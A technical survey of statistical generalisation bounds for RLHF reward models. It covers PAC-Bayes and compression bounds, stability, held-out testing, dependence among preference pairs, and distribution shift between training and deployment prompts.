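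For example, a divergence of 10,000 nats is about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. With 100,000 independent pairs, it gives a gap of about 0.22. A reward model that misranks 25 per cent of its training pairs would misrank at most 47 per cent of new ones, which is slightly better than a coin toss. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 2 million pairs at the same divergence, or a divergence of 460 nats with the original 100,000 pairs.

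Keeping the divergence at 10,000 nats is hard for a large network. Suppose the prior adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pretrained weight, and $\rho$ adds the same noise to every trained weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by $2s^2$, so training may move the weights a total distance of $141s$. For a network with 7 billion weights, this allows a typical change of $0.0017s$ per weight. The reward model would have to keep ranking well under noise about 600 times as large as the typical change from training. If training changes only a head of 4,096 weights, the typical change can be $2.2s$, so the limit is much easier to meet.

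The bound is also for a model drawn at random from $\rho$, but developers deploy one fixed network. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) notes that converting such bounds to a fixed network makes them much weaker. A bound based on code length needs no such conversion, but it covers the compressed model rather than the original.

### A PAC-Bayes bound for reward models

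*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states a PAC-Bayes bound on the ranking error of a reward model learned from independent preference pairs. The model first weights several objectives, such as safety, by how much each matters for the prompt. It then summarises each response as a list of features and computes the reward from the weights and features. The weights and features are both random, and the bound's complexity term is their divergence from fixed priors, summed over all the training pairs. This sum can grow as fast as the number of pairs, $n$, so more data need not shrink the generalisation gap that the bound allows. With an average divergence of 0.1 nats per pair, that gap is about 0.22 for any large dataset.

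The bound can never fall below 0.5. Under the priors, the features of both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, so the model would misrank at least half the pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of an event differs between two distributions by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Lowering the measured error to $0.5-a$ therefore requires an average divergence of at least $2a^2$ nats per pair, and the complexity term adds back at least $a$. That term is at least 0.25 for a reward model that misranks 25 per cent of its training pairs, and at least 0.4 for one that misranks 10 per cent. The formula also has no term for the network's weights, which training fitted to the same pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues claim a tighter guarantee than for ordinary reward models, but the bound gives that claim little support because it is always vacuous for ranking.

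### Informative bounds for rewards that a program checks

Compression has produced informative bounds for a related problem, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applied a code-length bound to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights.

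The researchers first trained a "teacher" by adding a fairly large set of trainable weights to the frozen model. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each to one of five values. The bound depends on the student's description length and measured accuracy, so searching for a good teacher did not itself weaken the bound. Training the student without a teacher lowered the bounds by 15 percentage points on average.

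Language models sample their answers, which adds a second source of randomness. Zhu, Alur and Kang treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. They estimated each student's accuracy from 4,096 training prompts, sampling 64 answers to each. The last column below comes from putting their figures into their formula, with $\delta=0.05$ and an allowance for the error in this estimate.

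| Task | Training prompts | Description of the student (bits) | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. For Text-to-SQL, which asks the model to turn questions into database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.56, while the original model scored 0.04. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, but the guarantees do not cover the teachers. Zhu, Alur and Kang point out that nobody has shown that such strong compression is possible for much larger models without losing accuracy.

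These results do not bound a reward model learned from preferences. The reward comes from a mathematics checker, unit tests, answer matching or database query results, so it has no estimation error. But the same code-length formula would apply to a reward model. For example, an update of 7,987 bits and 100,000 independent pairs would give a gap of 0.17. Zhu, Alur and Kang did not test whether a reward model would still rank responses well after such compression.

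*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound for policies trained on a learned reward. The divergence in the theorem covers only the error from testing the policy on finitely many prompts and responses. The theorem takes the reward model's own error as given and includes it as a separate term, so it does not bound that error.

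### Algorithmic stability

Another approach is based on how much a single training example can affect the result. A training algorithm has uniform stability $s$ if replacing any one example in any dataset changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most $s$. Bousquet and Elisseeff developed the theory in 2002.

Stability limits overfitting because replacing pair $i$ in the training set with an independent pair changes the trained model's loss on pair $i$ by at most $s$. Pair $i$ is new to the model trained with the replacement, so the gap between training loss and true loss, averaged over pairs and datasets, is at most $s$. This argument does not use the size of the class.

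Suppose a linear reward head is trained on frozen features of length at most 1, minimising the average log-loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of the weight vector. Replacing one of the $n$ training pairs moves the weight vector by at most $4/(\lambda n)$ and changes the log-loss on any pair by at most $8/(\lambda n)$. For $\lambda=0.01$ and 100,000 pairs, the expected gap between the training loss and the loss on new pairs from the same distribution is therefore at most 0.008, whether the head has 10 weights or 4,096. This penalty still allows weight vectors of length up to about 12, so it does not force the rewards to be tiny.

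Stability arguments bound the error of a reward model learned from preferences only when its features are frozen and the preference pairs are independent. They rely on the loss being convex, so that similar datasets give similar solutions. In full fine-tuning, where the loss is not convex, replacing one pair could lead gradient descent to a quite different solution.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use stability to study the policy that RLHF produces. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the algorithm can look up the true reward for the training prompts. Their main condition, on coverage, is that the part of a response's features outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of prompts. The best policy on the training prompts then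 falls short of the truly best policy by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of features.

Gradient methods add an error that shrinks with the number of steps $T$, as $T^{-1/4}$ if each step uses all the prompts and as $T^{-1/8}$ if each uses one. Matching the $1/\sqrt n$ rate therefore takes about $n^2$ steps in the first case and $n^4$ in the second. With 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps.

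Li and colleagues also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, a prompt could have at most 4,096 possible responses, far fewer than a language model can write. Their simulations, in 24 and 32 dimensions, match the predicted $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are known, so it does not bound the error of a reward model. Errors in learning the reward from comparisons would add to the error it does bound.

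### Following training step by step

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse how the scores change during training. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The language model itself then defines an implicit reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

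where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response has a high reward if training has made it more likely. The margin of a preference pair is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, so a margin of zero or less counts as an error.

In their main analysis, Im and Li train only the last layer of the network and assume that each response is one token (a word or piece of a word). Each training pair then affects another pair's margin in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts inside the network and the overlap between the pairs' preferred and rejected responses. Pairs whose margins are still small have more effect. If the data have enough structure, these effects add up predictably, which gives upper and lower bounds on every training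 margin throughout an initial period of training. By the end of this period, all the margins are between 0.027 and 1.10, so the model ranks every training pair correctly. Im and Li then show that the margin for a new prompt close to the training prompts behaves in much the same way.

The required structure is strict. The prompts concern $K$ values, such as risk aversion, and each value has one cluster of prompts that express it and one that express its opposite. The clusters are Gaussian, and different values lie in perpendicular directions. All the prompts in a cluster share the same preferred and rejected responses. The clusters must also be tight: the conditions keep a prompt's typical distance from the centre of its cluster below 4 per cent of the distance between the two opposite clusters. With $Q$ independent prompts in each cluster, the ranking error is at most

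$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values, the formula gives 1.7 with 700 prompts per cluster, which is vacuous, and 0.004 with 1,000. Im and Li conclude that ten values take more than 875 prompts per cluster for good generalisation. However, the theorem holds only with a probability of at least

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\big(c\sqrt Q/5,\;Q^{3/4}/256\big)\Big),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. For ten values, this expression is negative until each cluster has about 160,000 prompts, however large $c$ is. In the form that the main text gives, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing at 875 or 1,000 prompts.

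The experiments support the general picture better than they support the numbers. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, statements about different personality traits lay in nearly perpendicular directions once Im and Li had subtracted what all the statements shared. When they fully fine-tuned three language models on between 1 and 16 traits, test error rose almost linearly with the number of traits. The bound covers the implicit reward that DPO learns from preferences, but not the separate reward network that RLHF uses. Im and Li also limit the bound to test prompts from the training distribution.

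### Testing on fresh pairs

A held-out test requires none of these assumptions about the network, because Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to pairs that played no part in training. With 2,000 fresh independent pairs and 95 per cent confidence, the measured ranking error of one fixed reward model learned from preferences is within 0.030 of its true error on the distribution that supplied those pairs. The result does not extend to other distributions. A PAC-Bayes bound on 100,000 training pairs would match this margin if the divergence between posterior and prior were about 140 nats, or 200 bits.

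Developers often save several versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on the test. The checkpoints form a finite class fixed before the test, so the finite-class bound applies with $|H|$ equal to the number of checkpoints. For 100 checkpoints and the same 2,000 pairs, the margin grows only from 0.030 to 0.046. Tang and colleagues derive the same logarithmic dependence on the number of candidates for choosing among policies. The 100 candidates could also come from different runs, with different architectures or training data.

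The bound no longer holds when test results influence what the developer builds next, because the list of candidates is not fixed in advance. Suppose a developer tests 101 models that order every pair by coin toss, reverses each model that got more than half the pairs wrong, and combines all 101 by majority vote. Each model now tends to match slightly more than half of the test labels by chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On the 2,000 test pairs, the combined model has an expected measured error of about 43 per cent, although its true error is still 50 per cent. This gap of 0.07 is larger than the margin of 0.046 for choosing among 100 fixed models. With 1,001 coin-tossing models, the expected measured error falls to about 29 per cent.

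Developers adjust the training data, the learning rate and the architecture after seeing test scores. Each adjustment can pass some information about the test set into the next model.

The bound holds again once it accounts for this information. In the example, each test answers one yes-or-no question, whether to reverse the model, so the procedure can end in at most $2^{101}$ different models, all determined before the first test. The finite-class bound for a list of that length gives a margin of 0.14, which covers the gap of 0.07. If the developer sees exact scores and reacts to them freely, the list of possible models is much longer and nobody has written it down. To restore a margin of 0.030, the developer has to stop changing the model and test the final version on 2,000 new pairs.

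## Preference data that are not independent

The margin of 0.030 for a test on 2,000 pairs assumes that the pairs are independent. If labellers produced them by ranking nine responses to each prompt, the pairs come from only about 56 prompts, and the margin that holds without further assumptions is 0.18.

Preference pairs can depend on one another in several ways. Many pairs may share a prompt, so a prompt that the reward model handles badly produces many errors at once. Two pairs may share a response, so a labeller who misreads that response may get both labels wrong. One person may label thousands of pairs and bring the same habits to all of them. Developers may also choose later prompts or responses based on earlier labels.

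### The rankings behind InstructGPT

All of these occurred in the InstructGPT data, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labellers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

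*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. With $K$ responses to a prompt, each response took part in up to $K-1$ separate updates, so one pass over the pairs amounted to several passes over the responses. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses greatly improved accuracy and log-loss on validation data. It also took less computation, because the network scored each response once instead of once per pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that averaging also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

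Grouping the pairs changed how the network trained, but it did not make the data more independent. The 33,000 training prompts also included up to 200 from any one user, and about 40 contractors did the labelling. Most responses came from models trained on human demonstrations, but some came from policies that had already been trained against a reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so each user's prompts appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets. If a developer instead assigns 10 per cent of the individual pairs to the test set at random, a test pair from a ranking of nine responses has on average 31.5 training pairs from the same prompt. The trained model then depends on the test data, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

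### Counting prompts instead of pairs

The simplest remedy is to average the errors within each prompt. Let $Z_j$ be the fraction of prompt $j$'s pairs that a reward model misranks. Each $Z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $Z_j$ are independent if the prompts are. The finite-class bound then holds with the number of prompts in place of the number of pairs.

Suppose labellers rank nine responses to each of 10,000 prompts, which gives 360,000 pairs. For a million candidate reward models, treating these pairs as independent gives a generalisation gap of at most 0.005, but the valid bound is 0.030. The difference matters more for PAC-Bayes bounds, where at a divergence of 10,000 nats the bound rises from 0.12 to 0.71, which is vacuous for ranking.

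Counting prompts is pessimistic, because it treats 36 pairs as if they carried no more information than one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a model's errors on two pairs from the same prompt. With $n$ pairs in groups of $m$, the variance of the measured error is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for $n$ independent pairs. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent pairs that would give the same variance, is therefore

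$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$ and $m=36$, the denominator is 8 and the effective sample size is 45,000. It would be 360,000 for $\rho=0$ and 10,000 for $\rho=1$.

Bernstein's inequality turns the variance into a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. For one fixed reward model with $\rho=0.2$, it bounds the gap at 0.0065. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0064 for 45,000 independent pairs and 0.014 for 10,000.

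However, $\rho$ describes the errors of one reward model. A candidate that orders all nine responses correctly for some prompts and exactly backwards for others has $\rho=1$. A bound for the whole class must hold for such candidates too, so a developer cannot simply put 45,000 into the finite-class formula. Some versions of Bernstein's inequality estimate each candidate's variance from the data and give tighter bounds for those with low variance.

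### Pairs that share a response

Some of the correlation between comparisons that share a response would be there even if labellers ranked the responses at random. If three responses are equally good, the first beats both others with probability 1/3, whereas the probability would be 1/4 if the two comparisons were independent. Sun and colleagues note the same dependence in the Bradley-Terry model. If a labeller's biases towards the responses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, each comparison follows the Bradley-Terry model, but comparisons that share a response are not independent.

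When nine responses are equally good, the fraction of their 36 pairs that a fixed reward model misranks has 23/9, or about 2.6, times the variance it would have if the pairs were independent. This corresponds to $\rho=0.044$ and reduces the effective sample size from 360,000 to about 141,000. Any further correlation must come from the prompts or the labellers.

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) studies ranking rules learned from $n$ independent items, each with a numerical label. An average over all pairs of independent items is a U-statistic. The paper's basic bound uses the fact that this average can be computed by splitting the items into disjoint pairs, averaging over those pairs, and then averaging the results over all possible splits. The pairs within each split are independent, so the usual bounds apply with $n/2$ pairs.

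Nine responses to a prompt therefore count as four independent pairs, which gives the example an effective sample size of 40,000. Responses to the same prompt are independent only once the prompt is fixed, so this figure applies only to new responses to the same 10,000 prompts. For a guarantee that covers new prompts, the sample size is still the number of prompts.

Clémençon and colleagues point out that their basic bound would be just as good if the learner used only $n/2$ disjoint pairs. The additional pairs reduce the variance, but that bound ignores it. Their main theorem accounts for it and gives faster rates when the variance of a rule's estimated excess error shrinks as the rule approaches the best one.

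The number of items also limits how far a large set of pairs can reduce the error. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less!*, consider $N$ independent items, which form about $N^2/2$ pairs. Using all the pairs gives an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, and they prove that a number of pairs proportional to $N$ achieves the same rate. They also show that, for a given number of pairs, sampling pairs directly gives lower variance than sampling items and using every pair among them.

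Their aim is to save computation, but labellers face a similar choice. In the example, the labellers read 90,000 responses. Reading the same number as separate pairs, one pair per prompt, would produce 45,000 independent pairs, which is also the effective sample size of the rankings at $\rho=0.2$. For a model with a higher correlation, ranking nine responses gives less information per response read than separate pairs do, although it needs fewer prompts.

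### Dependency graphs

When the groups overlap, averaging within them is not enough. A dependency graph has one point for each preference pair and a line between any two pairs that may be dependent. If no line connects one set of pairs to another, the two sets must be independent. Zhang and Amini (2022) survey bounds based on such graphs in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*.

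The proofs colour the points so that linked points have different colours. All the pairs of one colour are then independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each colour separately, and a convexity argument combines the results. Janson's inequality of 2004 states that, for a fixed reward model,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}_P(r)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\chi},$$

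where $\chi$ is the fractional chromatic number, which is at most the number of colours needed. The effective sample size is therefore $n/\chi$. With rankings of nine responses, all 36 pairs from a prompt may depend on each other, so $\chi=36$ and the effective size is again 10,000.

Usunier and colleagues extended this in 2005 to all functions in a class at once, using a version of Rademacher complexity that adds up the complexities of the colours. For a linear head whose features and weight vector each have length at most 1, the bound on the gap in log-loss is 0.011 if the 360,000 pairs are independent and 0.064 if $\chi=36$. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) extends PAC-Bayes bounds to dependent data in the same way and applies the result to ranking.

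*Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) considers pairs that are dependent only if they share an item. Colouring them means splitting them into groups in which no item appears twice. Nine items form 36 pairs, which split into nine groups of four, so the 36 pairs again count as only four independent pairs.

These bounds require a developer to know which pairs may be dependent, but not how strongly. They are therefore easy to apply but very pessimistic when the dependence is weak and widespread. Suppose 40 labellers each supply 9,000 of the 360,000 pairs. If any two pairs from the same labeller may be dependent, $\chi$ is at least 9,000 and the effective sample size is at most 40. For a million candidates, the bound on the gap is then at least 0.47.

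The variance formula gives a less extreme answer. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.2 on pairs from the same prompt and 0.01 on pairs from different prompts but the same labeller. The effective sample size then falls from 45,000 to about 3,700. Collecting more pairs from the same 40 people cannot raise it above 4,000. Barreto and colleagues found the same levelling-off for a fixed number of raters.

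Ouyang and colleagues tested how much their reward models depended on particular labellers by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the group left out and 72.4 per cent for the training groups. The models had evidently learned mostly preferences that the groups shared, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test.

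### Pairs chosen after earlier labels

Ouyang and colleagues also describe collecting further comparisons on responses from the current best policy. Earlier labels influence which responses that policy generates, so any two comparisons may be dependent, and a dependency graph then gives an effective sample size of 1.

Martingale bounds avoid this problem. Fix a reward model $r$ in advance, and let $p_t$ be the probability, given everything collected so far, that $r$ misranks pair $t$. The difference between the actual outcome (1 for a misranked pair, 0 otherwise) and $p_t$ averages to zero whatever happened before. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then gives the same bound as for independent pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

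$$\Big|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(r)-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n p_t\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The union bound extends this to a finite class, so the gap for a million candidates and 10,000 pairs is still 0.03. But the theorem now bounds the average error over the successive distributions from which the developer drew the pairs, and the last policy's responses may make up only a small part of those pairs.

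Infinite classes can behave much worse when the developer chooses pairs adaptively. Suppose each candidate prefers the longer of two answers exactly when the prompt's difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a cut-off. There is one candidate for every possible cut-off, and the labels are coin tosses. The developer starts with a difficulty of 0.5 and then always picks the midpoint of the range of cut-offs that fit all the labels so far, so the next prompt is easier after a label for the longer answer and harder after a label for the shorter one.

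Some cut-off always fits every label, so the measured error is 0, even though each candidate had a 50 per cent chance of misranking every pair. With 10,000 independently drawn prompts, the gap for this class would be at most a few per cent.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari introduced sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs when each example may depend on the earlier signs. The class of cut-offs can fit these signs perfectly, so the theory gives no useful bound for that class. For linear rewards with bounded features and weights, the complexity still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The same theory underlies regret bounds for arbitrary sequences of prompts.

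### Fixed prompts and independent label noise

The bound on linear Bradley-Terry rewards in the data-weighted norm does not need independently drawn prompts. As before, $z_i$ is the feature difference in pair $i$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $z_iz_i^\top$. The label noise $\xi_i$ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the labeller preferred the first response, minus the true probability of that choice. Hold all the $z_i$ fixed. If the logistic curve has a slope of at least $\gamma$ over the relevant range, then comparing the log-loss at the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ gives

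$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le\frac{2}{\gamma}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_iz_i\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. The expected square of the norm on the right is

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E[\xi_i\xi_j]\,z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_j.$$

If the noise is independent, the terms with $i\ne j$ average to zero. Each $\xi_i^2$ averages at most $1/4$, and the products $z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_i$ add up to $nd$, where $d$ is the number of features. The expected square is therefore at most $d/(4n)$, and the typical error in reward differences on the training pairs is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$.

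This calculation holds however the prompts were chosen, provided that the choice did not depend on the labels. The prompts may repeat, come from a handful of users or be picked by hand. Chen and colleagues assume independent samples throughout, which is a stronger assumption than the linear case needs. If earlier labels did influence the choice, conditioning on the $z_i$ would give information about the noise, and the proof would need a martingale argument.

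When one person ranks nine responses to a prompt, the noise in the 36 resulting pairs is not independent. The cross terms between pairs from the same prompt therefore remain, and they can make the expected square up to 36 times larger. With $d = 4{,}096$ weights and $n = 360{,}000$ pairs, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.11. Replacing $n$ with the number of prompts, 10,000, raises it to 0.64.

The guarantee covers new pairs only as far as the training pairs cover their features. If a new pair has feature difference $z$, its error is at most

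$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Suppose the two responses in the new pair differ only in whether they cite sources, and that this feature varied in 1 per cent of the training pairs, independently of the other features. The second factor is then 10, so an error of 0.05 in the data-weighted norm allows an error of up to 0.5 on the new pair. If the feature varied in 0.01 per cent of the pairs, the factor would be 100, and if it never varied, there would be no limit on the error for the new pair.

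### Comparisons arranged in a tree

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* that dependence between responses can be useful, because comparing responses with shared openings can make a reward model more accurate. They represent the data for one fixed prompt as an "induced Bayesian network", a graph in which each point is a possible response. Some edges link responses that a labeller compared. Others link responses whose rewards are already related in the pretrained model, for example because the responses have similar meanings.

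One can estimate the reward difference between two responses that nobody compared by adding up the differences along a path of edges between them. The variances add up too. Qiu and colleagues measure uncertainty by the variance along the best path, averaged over random pairs of responses.

They compare two ways of generating responses. In a "chain-based" dataset, the language model writes each response independently. In a "tree-based" dataset, it writes openings and then several continuations of each, and labellers compare the complete responses.

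The theory favours trees when responses are very diverse and the similarity edges leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that dividing the responses into $M$ clusters reduces the average variance within a cluster in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $0<\alpha<1$. For a dataset of $n$ pairs, the bound for chains is then larger than the bound for trees by a factor of

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{1-\alpha}}{\ln\ln n},$$

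up to unspecified constants. For 20,000 pairs, this is about 1.4 if $\alpha=0.5$ but only 0.55 if $\alpha=0.9$, so the advantage may require far more data. Chains have the better bound when the similarity edges leave very little uncertainty, and the two bounds are equal for less diverse responses. Since all of these are upper bounds, a lower one for trees does not prove that trees actually leave less uncertainty.

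The results also depend on strong assumptions. Qiu and colleagues assume that each label gives the size of the reward difference, with logistic noise, rather than just the winner. They ignore information from all but the best path and treat responses on different main branches as entirely dissimilar. Most importantly, they assume that the trained reward model makes optimal inferences on the network. They justify this by analogy, because training pushes the model to satisfy all the comparisons jointly, but they do not prove it for gradient descent. They expect the analysis to extend easily to varied prompts, but their theorems cover only a single prompt.

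The experiments used a tree-based and a chain-based dataset of about 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks, with labels from GPT-4. Language models were then trained against the resulting reward models. Responses from the tree-based version won 74 per cent of comparisons in conversation, 63 per cent in mathematics and 58 per cent in dialogue summarisation, an average of 65 per cent.

GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, so its preferences may have influenced both training and evaluation. Accuracy on mathematics problems, which does not depend on GPT-4's preferences, rose from 43 per cent with chains to 51 per cent with trees. This is good evidence for the method, but not for the variance explanation. GPT-4 had the shared opening of tree-based responses as context, so those pairs may have been easier to label well.

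### Labellers who want different things

Hiring more labellers reduces the error that comes from relying on a few people's habits, but it does not remove disagreement about which answer is better. Suppose half the population prefers answer A to answer B with log-odds of 2, and the other half prefers B with the same log-odds. Each answer then wins half of all comparisons. With enough independent labels, a single reward model learns a reward difference of 0 and does no better than chance on this pair. A separate reward model for each group would mispredict about 12 per cent of that group's comparisons.

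If one group supplies three-quarters of the labels, A wins 69 per cent of the comparisons and the learned difference approaches 0.80. The choice of labellers therefore changes what the reward model estimates, and no effective sample size accounts for this. The Bradley-Terry assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out exclude the problem because they require the difference between a labeller's two biases to be drawn afresh from a logistic distribution in every comparison, so no labeller can have lasting tastes.

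Agreement rates alone cannot separate noise from lasting disagreement. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. This would happen if everyone shared the same preferences but picked the worse response 16 per cent of the time, or if everyone agreed on 45 per cent of the pairs and split into two equal, fixed camps on the rest. A developer could tell these cases apart by showing each labeller the same pair twice. A labeller would repeat their answer 72.6 per cent of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

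## Carrying a reward error bound to new prompts

The bounds so far, for both independent and dependent data, limit a reward model's error on prompts from the training distribution. Users send prompts from a different distribution, so a bound on deployment error also needs a limit on how far the two distributions differ.

In the earlier example, medical prompts make up 1 per cent of the training prompts and half of the deployment prompts. If the mix of prompts within the medical and non-medical groups stays the same, and we assume for now that responses are generated in the same way, the density ratio is 50 for every medical prompt and 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, for every non-medical prompt.

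### Weighting the training error

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of prompt $x$ in training and at deployment, and let $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ be the density ratio. For any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt,

$$\mathbb E_q[f]=\sum_x q(x)f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb E_p[w f].$$

Statisticians call this identity a change of measure. It is exact as long as every deployment prompt has some chance of appearing in training. The earlier reward model misranks 60 per cent of medical pairs and 10 per cent of the others, so its weighted training error is $0.01\times 50\times 0.60+0.99\times 0.505\times 0.10=0.35$, which equals its deployment error.

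A developer who knows the ratio of each prompt's deployment probability to its training probability can use these ratios as weights in training, a method called importance weighting. A general bound is based on the total training error rather than the error on each prompt, so it must hold for the worst possible spread of that error over the prompts.

The simplest bound replaces every ratio with the largest one, $W$. If $f$ is never negative, then $\mathbb E_q[f]\le W\,\mathbb E_p[f]$. This is of little use for ranking error. The model above has a training error of 10.5 per cent, so with $W=50$ the bound is 5.25, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Even the true reward function disagrees with the labels on 27 per cent of pairs whose rewards differ by 1, so on such pairs $W=2$ already puts the bound above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound multiplies label noise along with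 the model's own mistakes, even though label noise does not grow with the density ratio. Theorists therefore usually measure error against the true reward, so that a perfect model has zero error.

Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the difference between the learned and the true reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_q[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb E_p[we]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_p[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_p[e^2]}.$$

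The first square root depends only on the prompts, and in the example it is $\sqrt{0.01\times 50^2+0.99\times 0.505^2}$, or about 5.025. The second is the root-mean-square training error. If that error is 0.1, the average error at deployment is at most about 0.5025.

This bound has almost no slack. A reward model that scores every response to a medical prompt 1 too high and is exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square training error of $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$ and an average deployment error of 0.5. A model with errors of 0.995 on medical prompts and 0.010 on the others reaches the bound of 0.5025 exactly, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when the error is proportional to the density ratio.

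The factor from Cauchy-Schwarz cannot exceed $\sqrt W$, because $\mathbb E_p[w^2]=\mathbb E_q[w]\le W$, and it can be much smaller. Suppose one kind of prompt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and the rest hardly change. The largest ratio is 1,000, but the factor is only 1.41. Because the bound limits only the average error and these prompts make up just 0.1 per cent of deployment, a reward model could still be badly wrong on all of them.

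If the training data contain no medical prompts, the density ratio and both bounds are infinite. A reward model could then have zero training error and be wrong by any amount on half of the deployment prompts. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous before the share of medical prompts reaches zero. With a root-mean-square training error of 0.1, this happens once medical prompts make up less than about 0.25 per cent of the training data.

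### A prompt factor and a response factor

The responses usually change at deployment too, because they come from a policy trained with RLHF. Tang and colleagues allow for both changes. In their set-up, the training data are labelled prompts with responses from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which may be a mixture of several models, and the deployment data are new prompts with responses from the trained policy $\pi$. Both the learned and the true reward lie between 0 and 1.

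They apply the Cauchy-Schwarz argument to prompts and responses together. The density ratio is now the ratio of the probabilities of a prompt and response occurring together, and the square root of its mean square under the training distribution is their coverage coefficient $C$. It equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the mean squared distance of the ratio from 1. Their Lemma 5 states that the policy's average learned reward differs from its average true reward by at most

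$$C\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{train}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

Lemma 6 then splits the coefficient, $C\le C_{\mathrm{prompt}}\,C_{\mathrm{pol}}$, with

$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb E_p[w^2]},\qquad C_{\mathrm{pol}}=\sup_x\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

The prompt factor is 5.025 in the medical example. The response factor is 1 if the policy has not changed, and otherwise it depends on the prompt where the policy has changed most. The split is useful because labelling other prompts reduces the prompt factor, while keeping the policy closer to the reference policy reduces the response factor.

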